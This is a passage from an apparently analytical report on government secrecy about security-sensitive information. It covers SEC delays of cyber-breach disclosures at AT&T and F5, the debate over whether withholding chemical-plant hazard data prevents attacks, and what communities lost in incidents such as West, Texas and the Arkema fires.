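| Second | 30 more days | National security or public safety | Attorney General |
| Third, in extraordinary circumstances | 60 more days | National security only | Attorney General |
| Beyond that | No fixed limit | The Attorney General indicates that more time is necessary | SEC, by a special order |

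The Attorney General can thus postpone a report by up to 120 days. The Justice Department asks companies to request a second period at least five business days before the first one ends. If it refuses or does not reply, the company must file within four business days of the delay's expiry. The company also has four business days to file if the department decides early that the danger has passed.

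During a delay, company insiders who know about the attack are still barred from trading on it, and a company that tells one investor generally has to tell everyone. The SEC refused to add a specific ban on trading by insiders before the announcement, partly because it expected the announcement to come quickly. That reasoning is less convincing when the announcement takes two months.

### AT&T: 84 days

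On 19 April 2024 AT&T learned that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The company later reported that intruders had taken the files between 14 and 25 April from a workspace on another company's cloud service. The records covered May to October 2022 and one day in January 2023. They listed the numbers that nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers had called or texted, how often, and the total length of the calls. Some also identified the cell sites the phones had used. The files contained no names or messages, but AT&T acknowledged that people can often find the name behind a number online.

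AT&T contacted the FBI before it had decided whether the breach was material, as the guidelines recommend. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and a second on 5 June, and AT&T published its report on 12 July.

The dates fit the timetable closely. The department had to act within four business days of AT&T's decision, so AT&T cannot have decided before 3 May, two weeks after it learned of the breach. If it decided on Monday 6 May, for example, its report was due on Friday 10 May. Two full delays would have ended on 9 July, and the report would have been due four business days later, on 15 July.

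| Event | AT&T | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company learned of the breach | 19 April 2024 | 9 August 2025 |
| First delay approved | 9 May (day 20) | 12 September (day 34) |
| Second delay approved | 5 June (day 47) | None reported |
| Public report | 12 July (day 84) | 15 October (day 67) |
| Days from first approval to report | 64 | 33 |

After the announcement, the FBI said that it had exchanged information with AT&T during the delays, and that this had helped both its investigation and the company's response. AT&T said it understood that the authorities had caught at least one person, but it did not say that secrecy had made the arrest possible. The authorities arrested two more suspects in the wider hacking campaign later in 2024, after the breach was public, so the evidence that the delays helped to catch anyone is weak.

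The FBI may have had a more direct reason for caution. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the bureau believed the stolen records included its own agents' calls and texts, and that it had been trying to protect the identities of confidential informants. If so, the thieves or potential buyers could have learned from an early announcement how valuable the data was.

But the same reasoning applies to many AT&T customers. A person hiding from a violent partner, or a reporter with a secret source, had as much reason as an FBI agent to worry about a list of calls. About 110 million customers did not know that anyone had taken their records, so they could not warn the people they had called or watch for scams that used them. *Wired* reported that AT&T paid a hacker about $370,000 in May 2024 to delete the data, but customers could not judge whether to trust the hacker to do so.

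Investors probably lost less from the delay than customers did. AT&T said in July that the breach had not materially affected its operations and was unlikely to affect its finances. The SEC wrote the rule for investors, but the delay also affected customers, who had no part in the decision.

### F5: 67 days

F5, a Seattle company, makes equipment and software that many large companies and government agencies use to manage and protect traffic to their applications. On 9 August 2025 it learned that hackers working for a foreign government had broken into its systems. The hackers had kept their access for a long time and downloaded some of the source code for BIG-IP, F5's main product line, along with information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed or fixed. Some of the files described how a small share of customers had set up their equipment.

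The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September, and F5 announced the breach on 15 October. A single 30-day delay could explain that date if F5 decided on 9 September that the breach was material, because its report would then have been due on 15 September.

At least 30 of the 67 days passed before F5 decided that the breach was material, and the delay itself accounts for at most 33. There is no public evidence that F5 stalled, and a company may need weeks to work out what a skilled intruder took. But the 30-day limits apply only after that decision, so a company can keep a breach secret for a month without asking anyone. Deadlines for reporting AI incidents also depend heavily on which event they are counted from.

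The case for secrecy was stronger at F5 than at AT&T. On the day of the announcement F5 released updates for its products, and CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to install the most important ones by 22 October. If F5 had announced the breach in September, before the updates were ready, other hackers would have learned that there were unfixed flaws worth looking for, and the intruders might have learned that they had been detected.

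The delay left F5's customers knowing less about the weaknesses of their equipment for a month than a hostile government did. If they had been told, they could have searched their networks for signs of intrusion, changed passwords or disconnected the equipment's control panels from the internet, even without an update. F5 said it knew of no attacks that used the undisclosed flaws, which suggests that the delay did not harm customers, though a company can report only attacks that it or its customers have detected.

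Investors had more at stake than in the AT&T case. F5's shares fell about 10% the day after the announcement, and later in October the company forecast slower growth, partly because it expected the breach to disrupt sales. Anyone who bought shares between mid-September and 15 October paid a price that did not reflect what the company knew.

### How often the Justice Department grants delays

The best-known delays are those by AT&T and F5, but nobody outside the government knows how many there have been. The Justice Department publishes no count of requests, approvals or refusals. The text of the exception does not require a company to mention the delay when it files, and a company whose request failed would have little reason to disclose it.

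The number of delays is probably small, because few companies file under Item 1.05. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites a tracker kept by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which counted 29 such filings in the two years after the SEC clarified the rule's scope in 2024. Another 50 companies announced incidents voluntarily under a different heading, which the SEC recommends for incidents that a company has not judged material. If the 29 mandatory filings include those from AT&T and F5, at least two of them came after a delay.

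Hackers would learn very little from an annual total, especially if the department published it months afterwards. The public could use it to see whether the department refuses requests and how often it extends delays. Item 1.05 requires nothing like the quarterly reports that the nuclear regulator once had to send Congress.

The department has also moved its 2023 announcement of the guidelines, *Justice Department Issues Guidelines in Response to National Security and Public Safety*, to an archive whose contents are marked as possibly outdated. F5 received its delay in September 2025, so the procedure remained in use after the change of administration that January.

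### The campaign for repeal

In May 2025 the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and four banking associations petitioned the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 (Free Writings, *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure*, 2025).

They argue that banks already report incidents confidentially to their regulators, who can act without alerting attackers. The government would still learn of a serious breach, but investors might not. Meanwhile, the groups have lobbied Congress to keep a 2015 law that protects companies that privately share information about threats. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told American Banker that the groups treat private sharing and public reporting as substitutes when they are complementary. Private sharing gives defenders technical detail, and public reports show investors how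 well a company manages its risks.

Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America worries that attackers could use AI to monitor the SEC's public database and automatically scan the systems of any bank that reports an incident. This is a version of the aggregation problem. Dalton replied that the reports do not identify the flaw or the attackers' method. *American Banker* also cites British and Google assessments from 2024 and early 2025, which found that AI mostly sped up familiar methods of attack. Those assessments are weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026. But even with more capable AI, a report gives a scanner only the bank's name, and an attacker with cheap automated tools could scan every bank without waiting for one to file.

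The evidence for the argument about ransom is more direct. Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner who defends companies in these disputes, says hackers have mentioned the SEC's deadline in negotiations with their victims. One gang reported its victim to the SEC. The delay does little for these companies, because pressure to pay a ransom is not usually a risk to national security or public safety. A short, narrow exception for ransom negotiations might address the problem without repealing the rule, but it would also keep investors from knowing when a company is deciding whether to pay.

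In April 2026 the same five groups asked again, this time as part of a wider SEC review of disclosure rules. Free Writings reports that they also wanted to end the yearly reports on how companies manage cyber risk, and would accept much narrower versions of both requirements if the SEC would not repeal them. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they asked for the same changes for foreign companies, which report incidents on a different form.

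The politics favour them. DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) notes that both Republican-appointed commissioners opposed the rule in 2023, and that Republican appointees now have a majority under the chairman, Paul Atkins. One of the dissenters, Hester Peirce, is part of that majority.

Yet as of December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed repealing Item 1.05. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), published in late November, describes proposals to let companies report their finances twice a year instead of quarterly, simplify reports on executives' pay and drop the federal rule on shareholder proposals. The SEC would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments before repealing the cyber rule, so companies must still report material incidents within four business days, and the Attorney General can still postpone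 the reports. If the SEC repeals Item 1.05, the provision for delay will end too, and a company like F5 could wait until its next regular financial report to disclose a breach, or longer if its lawyers concluded that the general rules did not require it to do so.

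## Whether withholding information made attacks harder

Withholding a document can prevent an attack only if the attacker needs a fact in it, cannot get that fact any other way, and would give up, fail or lose time without it. If a saboteur can see a chlorine tank from the road, hiding its location protects nobody. Most of the evidence on these conditions concerns chemical plants, because Congress ordered the government to assess the danger there before writing rules on access.

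### The Justice Department's assessment of 2000

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) examines whether posting the offsite consequence analyses online would lead to more terrorism or other crime. The department's analysts studied trends in terrorism at home and abroad, and criminals' growing interest in weapons of mass destruction. They then used expert judgement, rather than measurement, to assess how much each item in an analysis would help someone who wanted to cause a large release.

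The department's analysts reasoned that weapons of mass destruction are hard to make or buy, so terrorists might find it easier to blow open a tank of toxic gas. Thousands of facilities held such chemicals, and almost half of those that had filed plans reported that more than 1,000 people lived within reach of a toxic release. Nobody had yet caused such a release in the United States, but the authorities had twice caught domestic groups planning one in the previous two years. Abroad, armies and terrorist groups had used bombs to cause such releases. The department concluded that the danger of an attempt in the foreseeable future was "real and credible".

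The April 2000 proposal by EPA and the Department of Justice summarises how the analysts ranked the data.

| Information | Use to an attacker | Danger if posted online |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to endpoint; residents, public places and natural areas within it; any map | Comparing plants and choosing the one where a release would do most damage | Greatest |
| Name of the chemical, release scenario, quantity, rate and duration | Understanding roughly how to cause a release | Lower, but still appreciable |
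| Passive and active safety systems | Some relevance to causing a release | Least, because attackers were unlikely to use it or could easily find it already |

The department worried that a website would let anyone, including agents of hostile governments, search anonymously, giving an attacker "one-stop shopping" across 15,000 facilities. It considered paper copies that people could take home similarly dangerous, since one person could scan and post them online.

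The assessment compared posting the data with not posting it, and did not show that plants would be safe if the data stayed secret. EPA had already told a House committee chairman in a 1998 letter that it and the FBI recognised that plants might be targets "even without the sensitive data on the Internet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Drops Plan to Put Disaster Data on the Web*. EPA never posted the worst-case sections, so the groups caught in the late 1990s must have chosen their targets without them.

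### What an attacker needs to know

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, studied attackers' needs more directly. After the 2001 attacks, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery to the military, and the US Geological Survey asked RAND how attackers could exploit the location data that federal agencies publish. For *Mapping the Risks*, RAND researchers imagined attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks, estimated the damage from each, and used the results to work out what information attackers would want.

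RAND researchers found that choosing a target and planning an attack require different information. An attacker choosing a target must know what exists and where, which is easy to learn from public sources. To plan the attack, he needs reliable, current details of the site's layout, weak points and security, which are much scarcer. The researchers expected him to get these by watching the site, reading engineering textbooks and trade journals, or talking to people who know that kind of plant. They also distinguished critical information, without which the attack could not go ahead, from information that is only useful.

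An offsite consequence analysis mainly helps an attacker choose a target, because it estimates how far a chemical cloud would travel but does not describe a plant's guards. RAND considered choosing a target the easier part of planning an attack. Attackers could already find a chemical plant through ordinary sources, but the Justice Department was concerned that the analyses would make it easier to compare thousands of them.

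The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, reported in 2003 that 123 plants had worst-case scenarios that could put more than a million people at risk. That is fewer than 1% of the roughly 15,000 facilities with plans. An attacker with the full database could find the 123 plants in one search, but one who looked for large stores of toxic gas near big cities would probably find some of them without reading any plans. The data would therefore be useful to an attacker, but they do not seem critical.

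The nuclear regulator's safeguards information includes alarm layouts and guards' response times, the kind of planning detail that RAND considered scarce, so an attacker has more to gain from a leaked security plan than from a worst-case distance.

### Whether the facts are available elsewhere

RAND also examined what the government was publishing. Its team searched more than 5,000 federal websites and identified 465 federal sources of location data (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*). From these sources, the team chose 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6%, at most 37, looked useful to an attacker, and none was critical. Fewer than 1%, at most six, were both useful and unique, meaning that no similar information was readily available elsewhere. Federal agencies had already stopped publishing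 those.

The team also searched more than 2,000 other websites and sampled over 300 sources outside the federal government, including companies, universities, states and foreign organisations. Many offered the same information or better. In one case study, a federal agency's website had a map showing the location of an oil platform off the California coast, but a nautical chart and a county map showed it too.

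These results suggest that most of the location data agencies removed after 2001 gave attackers little they could not find elsewhere. RAND's selection favoured sensitive material, so the share of all federal location data that was useful to attackers was probably even smaller. But the researchers judged usefulness themselves, without access to what real attackers had consulted, and did not rule out that someone could exploit public data.

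The RAND study also excluded information already exempt from FOIA on security grounds, which seems to include the worst-case analyses. It excluded the aggregation problem too, meaning new sensitive information that someone might create by combining data from several sources. Its figure of under 1% therefore cannot settle the argument over searchable databases.

In 2000 the Justice Department, which wrote the chemical rule with EPA, said that people needed some technical skill to turn other public information into something comparable to the worst-case data. EPA said that skilled and motivated people could estimate the consequences of a release "with relative ease", but that the general public was unlikely to try. Together, these statements suggest that withholding the analyses mostly stops people with little skill or time, which would include an impulsive attacker but also most people living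 nearby. It would only inconvenience a group that had recruited a chemical engineer.

Some facts really are hard to get elsewhere, such as the flaws in F5's products before the company released its updates in 2025.

### Whether missing facts stop an attack

Withholding information is more likely to change an attack than to prevent it. RAND's researchers pointed out that a terrorist group without detailed drawings could use a weapon that damages a larger area, attack from a distance, or strike a less heavily defended part of the site. Defenders also have to block every source of an essential fact, because an attacker needs only one.

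Secrecy can save lives by changing an attacker's target, even if it doesn't prevent the attack. If it led a group to choose a plant near 2,000 people instead of one near a million, the possible death toll would be far lower, but a count of attacks would not show the benefit. This is the best argument for hiding comparisons between plants.

Slowing an attacker down can also help, because having to visit a site, telephone an office or show identification gives the police more chances to notice. But nothing in the public record shows that the identification check at the reading rooms has deterred or exposed anyone.

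### The record of attacks on chemical plants

*Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical "Chemical" Infrastructure* (Ackerman, Bale and Moran, 2004) uses a catalogue of 1,874 attacks on infrastructure worldwide between 1933 and 2004. Very few involved the chemical industry. In 1974 a left-wing group bombed a Dow plastics plant in Greece to protest American support for the Greek government. In 1985 another group bombed a Union Carbide battery plant in Australia in revenge for Bhopal, and put a bomb in a mailbox next to Bayer's headquarters in Brussels.

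These attackers seem to have chosen companies for what they represented, so a list of plants ranked by potential casualties would have helped them little. Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties and might have chosen differently, and the study noted recent information that the pattern could be changing. The researchers warned that the small number of cases made it hard to draw conclusions. If past attacks were a guide, they thought the first priority should be better perimeter security at each plant, to keep bombs out.

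To support its 2024 rule on chemical plants, EPA cited two studies of deliberate attacks on industry, published in 2018 and 2021. As EPA describes the 2021 study, the researchers documented 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries and found no terrorist attack on a North American plant after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines.

EPA has also summarised the studies as showing that access to information did not contribute to deliberate crimes. To show this, researchers would have to compare places or periods with more and less public information, not only count incidents. EPA said that no industry now in its programme had suffered "any intentional events" since the 1970s. This claim is broader than the finding about terrorism, because it would also rule out sabotage by an angry employee.

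In February 2026, even as it proposed to limit what people can search for, EPA said it was "not aware of any new data" linking the publication of sensitive plan information to more crime or deliberate releases. Because the statement covers only new data, it leaves in place the 2000 assessment that EPA relied on in its 2019 rule. EPA also said that the Toxics Release Inventory, public for decades, shows that the government can publish data about plants and chemicals without increasing security risks.

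In *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research*, a comment for a network that tracks changes to federal environmental data, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) called the 2000 assessment outdated. They asked EPA to restore the full data tool or provide "irrefutable evidence" that doing so would put more people at risk than it protected, but no agency could produce such evidence about events this rare. They also argued that the government cannot treat an attack on a plant as potentially catastrophic while loosening the safety rules that would limit the damage. That is a fair criticism of the proposal as a whole, but it does not show that publication is harmless.

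### The reply from two former security officials

Bridget Bean was acting director of CISA, the federal infrastructure security agency, until May 2025, and Trevar Kolodny was a policy analyst in its chemical security office. In May 2026 they sent EPA a comment, writing as individuals. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank where both are visiting fellows, has posted it online.

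Critics of the 2021 study object that it counted only incidents that had happened. The government keeps most information about threats to chemical plants secret, so a public database leaves out the plots that investigators stopped. The two plots the Justice Department mentioned in 2000 would not appear in it. They also say that a CISA programme, which has since lapsed, regularly identified people with terrorist ties seeking access to restricted areas of high-risk plants.

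This is a good reason not to treat the absence of attacks as proof that nobody is interested in carrying them out. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing data, because people who apply for work or access at a plant are trying to get inside, and withholding documents from the public would not stop them. The comment also cites the ransomware attack that shut the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 and Iranian hacks of control equipment at Pennsylvania water plants. It does not claim that the hackers used published hazard data, and it describes no plotter who did. It acknowledges that none of these threats has so far led to a chemical release.

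They also argue that, under the 2024 rule, an adversary would have had to gather information from thousands of separate plants, and that this difficulty was a "meaningful, if imperfect, security feature". EPA's proposed tool would remove it by putting the data in one place, where anyone could search it anonymously.

The argument has two factual weaknesses. EPA's earlier data tool had already removed this difficulty for about a year, and the proposed tool would be harder to search. The comment also says that one search could return offsite consequence analyses for thousands of plants, but EPA's proposal would keep those analyses in the reading rooms. The tool would lack the distances and population figures that the Justice Department considered most dangerous in 2000.

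Some of the concern remains after these corrections. The tool would show chemical names, which the department thought carried an appreciable risk, and a user could combine them with population maps. A simple program could probably rebuild the national list by running the tool's county searches.

### One database against many old copies

Once somebody has copied a whole database, restricting the original does little to stop people from comparing its contents. *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000), by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that thought the reading-room rule too weak, says environmental advocates had threatened to post the worst-case data themselves if EPA did not. Congress acted before anyone could get the full set from EPA, so the restriction on the worst-case analyses had a better chance of working than the removals after September 2001, which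 covered material that had already been online.

How useful an old copy is to an attacker depends on how quickly the information in it changes. A chemical plant may keep the same tanks and neighbours for decades, so an old list can still help someone choose a target. Guard rotas and passwords change much faster, and RAND found that attackers need current information to plan an assault. This gives some support to the nuclear regulator's decision to leave old documents in local libraries. An agency also gains little by removing lists of hazardous sites that others have already copied, because those copies stay useful.

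Scattered copies are less dangerous than a single collection if gathering them takes a lot of work. Bean and Kolodny warn that large language models make it easier to extract targets from a public database. But the same models can collect and compare documents from thousands of separate web pages. If they become good enough at this, scattering information online will provide little protection, and agencies will have to decide whether each fact is dangerous on its own. Paper records in a reading room would still be harder to collect, for both attackers and researchers.

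### When attacks are rare and threat data are secret

The absence of attacks is weak evidence for either side. Suppose that without restrictions terrorists would attack an American chemical plant once in 50 years on average, and that secrecy halves the rate. Over 25 years, if attacks happen independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 61% without secrecy (e^−0.5) and 78% with it (e^−0.25), so a period without attacks would be likely in both cases. The real record is also hard to interpret, because the run of years without a terrorist attack on a North American plant began well before facilities filed the first risk management plans.

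Even if there were more attacks, other changes would make the effect of withholding information hard to isolate. Plants have added guards and fences, the federal chemical security programme has begun and ended, and terrorist groups have changed. GAO found in 2003 that nobody had comprehensively assessed security at chemical plants, so there is no good baseline for judging what made them safer.

The evidence supports treating types of information differently. It is reasonable to withhold current security plans and details of unrepaired weaknesses, because they are hard to find elsewhere and help with the difficult part of an attack. The case for limiting bulk access to worst-case comparisons is plausible but unproven, and the expected benefit is more in making an attack less deadly than in preventing it. The public record offers very little support for removing accident histories, emergency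 plans or ordinary maps.

Foiled plots could provide better evidence than completed attacks, because there are more of them. The Justice Department disclosed in 2000 that the authorities had stopped two plots in two years. At that pace, there would now be dozens of cases to compare. The government could publish how many of the plotters had collected federal hazard documents, and which kinds they had used, some years after each case closed.

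## What neighbours, emergency responders and the public lost

When the government withholds hazard information, people lose the chance to act on it. Nobody has measured that loss for chemical plants' worst-case scenarios, because Congress restricted access to them within weeks of the first filings. The best evidence comes from other disclosure laws and from accidents in which people did not know what was burning nearby.

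### EPA's forecast of the benefits

The Justice Department assessed the danger of posting the scenarios online, while EPA assessed the benefits of making them public. In its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000), EPA predicted a "significant reduction in the number and severity" of accidents but could not quantify it. From mid-1994 to mid-1999, the facilities that filed plans had about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or stay indoors. Almost 80% of these accidents happened at plants that already had to follow federal workplace rules for preventing them.

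The forecast relied mainly on the Toxics Release Inventory, the public record of factories' emissions. Reported emissions fell by about 43% between 1988 and 1997. EPA found that seven companies the press had repeatedly named among the country's worst polluters cut their emissions by 65% to 95% between 1990 and 1996. It also found that nine plants the press had criticised reduced their emissions, while similar plants in the same regions that had escaped attention did not.

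EPA called this an informal assessment, and the comparison of companies is weak evidence. The seven companies had some of the highest emissions in the country, so they had more to cut and might have moved closer to the average anyway. The comparison of matched plants is better evidence, but it covered only nine pairs, and the plants that drew press coverage may also have drawn more inspections.

EPA studied accident reports from Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Virginia. Releases of hazardous substances from fixed sites fell by 60% from their 1992 peak, while oil spills and transport accidents, which were subject to much less disclosure, showed no clear trend. But measuring from the peak year exaggerates the fall, and new federal workplace rules on chemical processes also dated from 1992. The figures cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of the rules.

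EPA's most direct evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour came from Delaware and Nevada. Both states already required accident-prevention reports, which outsiders could see only on request. When the federal programme was about to make similar reports public, a number of plants switched chemicals or stored less so that they would not have to file. These plants had probably already paid most of the cost of complying, so EPA thought publicity was the likely reason.

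Published accident scenarios also led one plant to change its chemicals sooner. The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, D.C., used chlorine and sulphur dioxide, and voluntarily described its release scenarios in the public summary of its risk management plan. In late 1999 *The Washington Post* used them in a series about poor safety at the works. The city promised to fix the problems, and the operator decided to replace its chlorine a year and a half earlier than planned. This also left less chlorine for an attacker to release, a benefit that people assessing what the documents would reveal to terrorists could easily miss.

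### Who uses the information

In 2000, about 560,000 facilities had to report their hazardous chemicals to local emergency planning committees. Members of the public asked to see these reports about 3,500 times a year, or roughly once per committee. RTK-Net, a website that carried emissions data, received about 240,000 searches a year. Scorecard, where the group Environmental Defense ranked plants and explained the health effects of their emissions, received about 600,000 page views a month. A page view takes much less effort than a written request, so the comparison overstates the difference in interest, but it shows how much inconvenience discourages people.

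Public meetings attracted few people unless there had already been an accident. A California public agency held seven meetings about its worst-case scenarios and sent between 500 and 1,000 invitations for each, but usually two to five people came. A meeting in Henderson, Nevada, where two major accidents had happened in 11 years, drew 500 people. In West Virginia's Kanawha Valley, companies instead presented their scenarios at a shopping centre on a Saturday in 1994. Residents then formed groups and pressed the companies to discuss safer chemicals.

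Disclosure can work even if few people read the data themselves. In the early years of the emissions inventory, most reporters waited for the government or campaign groups to interpret the figures. A ban on copying therefore most directly harms a small number of reporters, researchers and campaigners, but the public also loses the rankings and articles they would have produced. Counting visits to reading rooms does not measure this loss.

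### How companies and utilities responded

Economists have tested the effect of disclosure more carefully than EPA did. In *Pollution as News*, James Hamilton (1995) compared companies' share prices when EPA first published the emissions inventory, in June 1989, with the prices predicted from each company's usual relationship to the market. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value on the day of publication, which suggests that investors learned something new.

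Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found in *Information as Regulation* that the 40 companies with the largest such falls in share price later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This is consistent with pressure from investors, although these companies may also have had the cheapest opportunities to improve.

Drinking water is a closer comparison to hazard warnings, because customers can read about a danger in their own homes. A 1996 law required water utilities to report their violations of safety standards to customers every year. Utilities with more than 10,000 customers had to mail the reports, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003. It compared the change in violations at utilities that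 had to mail reports with the change at the others.

The mailing requirement led the larger utilities to reduce their total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. A general improvement in water treatment would explain this only if it favoured large utilities at about the same time. The study covers one state and a service that people use every day, so the percentages may not apply to chemical plants. But it suggests that the method of delivery matters, since smaller utilities also had to report their violations.

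### Gains on paper

Companies estimate their own emissions for the inventory, and some of the reported decline came from changes in their methods. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match a fall in measured pollution. It also checked the first digits of the figures, because in many sets of real measurements 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The monitor readings for lead and nitric acid followed this pattern but the companies' reports did not, which suggests that some plants were not reporting accurately.

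Companies can also move pollution instead of preventing it. Madhu Khanna, Wilma Quimio and Dora Bojilova (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, found that chemical companies whose shares fell after repeated disclosures released less waste on site but sent more of it elsewhere. The total they generated hardly changed. This might have helped the plants' neighbours but harmed people who lived near the disposal sites.

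In a 2009 study, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found that some Massachusetts water utilities took extra samples when a test for bacteria came back positive, which lowered the share of positive results and helped them avoid a violation. The extra sampling could account for part of the improvement in the 2008 study, although utilities had a reason to do it even before they had to mail reports.

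Rankings can also mislead. Early press rankings counted pounds of chemicals, so a plant that released a lot of a mild chemical could look worse than one that released a little of a deadly one. EPA acknowledged that fear of bad publicity could divert money from more serious dangers, but thought this was a reason to publish more detail. The worst-case scenarios avoid part of the problem because their distances account for toxicity.

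The studies show that disclosure changes behaviour, and that companies report larger improvements than they make. They are little help in estimating how many accidents publishing the hidden scenarios would have prevented. Explosions are harder to conceal than emissions, so accident figures are probably harder to improve without preventing accidents, but accidents are also too rare for the figures to show the effect of every new rule.

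### West, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings, including schools and a nursing home.

Secrecy did not cause this disaster. Texas chemical inventories were public at the time, and the company had told the state that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate. Its risk management plan dealt with ammonia gas instead, because EPA's programme does not cover ammonium nitrate. A resident who visited a reading room to see the plant's worst-case scenario would have learned nothing about the explosion hazard.

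The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2016 that the volunteer firefighters did not understand how quickly the fertilizer could explode. They had not planned for a fire at the plant, had no system for managing a large incident, and had received little training on ammonium nitrate. The available technical guidance was limited and contradictory. The firefighters needed someone to turn an inventory entry into a simple instruction, such as how far to withdraw if the building caught fire.

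The public inventory was most useful after the explosion. Reporters found the 270-ton figure within days, and learned that the company had not reported the fertilizer to the Department of Homeland Security, although chemical security rules required it to. In May 2013, Reuters used data from 29 states to estimate that at least 800,000 Americans lived near sites with large stores of ammonium nitrate. The 1999 law prevents officials from publishing this kind of national comparison with the worst-case data.

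In 2016 federal investigators concluded that someone had set the fire deliberately. Nobody has been charged, and others dispute the finding. If the investigators are right, the fire is an exception to EPA's statement that the industries in its programme had suffered no intentional events since the 1970s. There is no public evidence that an arsonist needed hazard data.

### The Texas ruling of 2014

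In May 2014, a year after the explosion, Texas attorney general Greg Abbott ruled that the state health department must withhold the chemical inventories. He relied on a 2003 state law that protects information likely to help someone build a chemical or explosive weapon. The department had released the inventories for years, including to reporters covering West.

Abbott said that residents could drive around and ask companies what they stored, but some companies turned away reporters who tried. The federal right-to-know law still entitled people to request the inventories in writing and fire departments to receive them directly, so the ruling did not change firefighters' access. Residents, however, lost a central office that could answer questions about any plant in the state and had to rely on local committees, many of which barely functioned.

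Researchers and reporters lost more, because they could no longer get a current statewide list to repeat the comparisons they had made in 2013. In 2015 the Texas legislature addressed the failures at West more directly by requiring companies to keep ammonium nitrate away from flammable materials and giving fire marshals more power to inspect the sites. But without the inventories, outsiders found it harder to learn which sites the marshals ought to visit, so they could not easily check whether the state was doing its job.

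### A security label at Institute, West Virginia

A case from 2008 is better evidence that a security law can hide a safety problem. On 28 August 2008, a tank exploded and killed two workers at Bayer CropScience's plant at Institute. Union Carbide had formerly owned the plant, and a leak there in 1985 had helped lead Congress to pass the right-to-know law. A nearby tank held about 13,700 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands at Bhopal.

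That night, county emergency staff could not get clear information from the plant about what was burning. They advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors for over three hours as a precaution. The CSB criticised the communication between the company and the county. No federal security rule stopped Bayer from telling the county what was on fire, so this was a failure of company practice and emergency planning.

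Bayer invoked security later, in early 2009, when the CSB planned a public meeting about the explosion. The company claimed that a 2002 port security law covered much of the information, because the plant had a dock for barges. The CSB postponed the meeting while it worked out what it could discuss. In April, Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, told a House subcommittee that the company had also wanted to avoid bad publicity and public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate.

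That autumn Congress banned the use of this label to conceal violations or prevent embarrassment. Bayer had announced in August 2009 that it would cut its store of methyl isocyanate by 80%, and in 2011 it stopped making the chemical at Institute. Much of the pressure on Bayer came from the explosion itself, but residents could argue about the second tank only because they knew it was there.

### The Arkema fires of 2017

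In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded an Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, that made organic peroxides, which can decompose and burn if they get too warm. The plant lost its refrigeration, and the chemicals caught fire in trailers where workers had moved them. More than 200 residents within a mile and a half of the plant had to evacuate and could not go home for about a week. The CSB found that 21 people sought medical attention after fumes drifted across a nearby highway, which the authorities had kept open for hurricane relief.

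Arkema named the chemicals but would not publish its full inventory or a map of where it kept them. An executive said the company was balancing the public's right to know against the public's right to be secure. Because of the 2014 ruling, residents and reporters could not simply get the inventory from the state, so the company's decision mattered much more.

Residents who wanted to know what they might have breathed, or whether it was safe to return, had to trust a company that would not show them the complete inventory. The missing inventory did not start the fires, and the CSB's main concern was that industry had too little guidance on preparing for floods. It probably did not cause most of the injuries either, since emergency officials knew that the peroxides could burn and had already ordered an evacuation. Officials also restricted safety records at the Erwin nuclear plant and after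 the Oroville evacuation. In each case, it is clearer that people lost a way to question decisions than that they lost physical protection.

Chernila and Pacenza give a more recent example in their comment on EPA's 2026 proposal. They say neighbours and responders lacked essential information when an explosion hit the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, because EPA had taken the plant's risk management plan offline in 2025. The complaint is fair for neighbours but weaker for responders, who can get electronic access as officials. The comment does not describe anyone who looked for the plan and failed to find it.

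They also cite the 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, where the CSB found poorly maintained safety systems, inadequate training and unclear instructions. Publishing more information might have helped outsiders notice such weaknesses, but the refinery's managers were already responsible for correcting them.

### Why the accident counts differ

Advocates and EPA also disagree about whether accidents are still common enough to justify more disclosure. EPA counted 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall of 45%. Because the number of registered facilities also fell, the accident rate fell slightly less, by about 41%. It is unclear whether these totals cover all facilities in the programme or only those with the most complex processes, because EPA describes them both ways.

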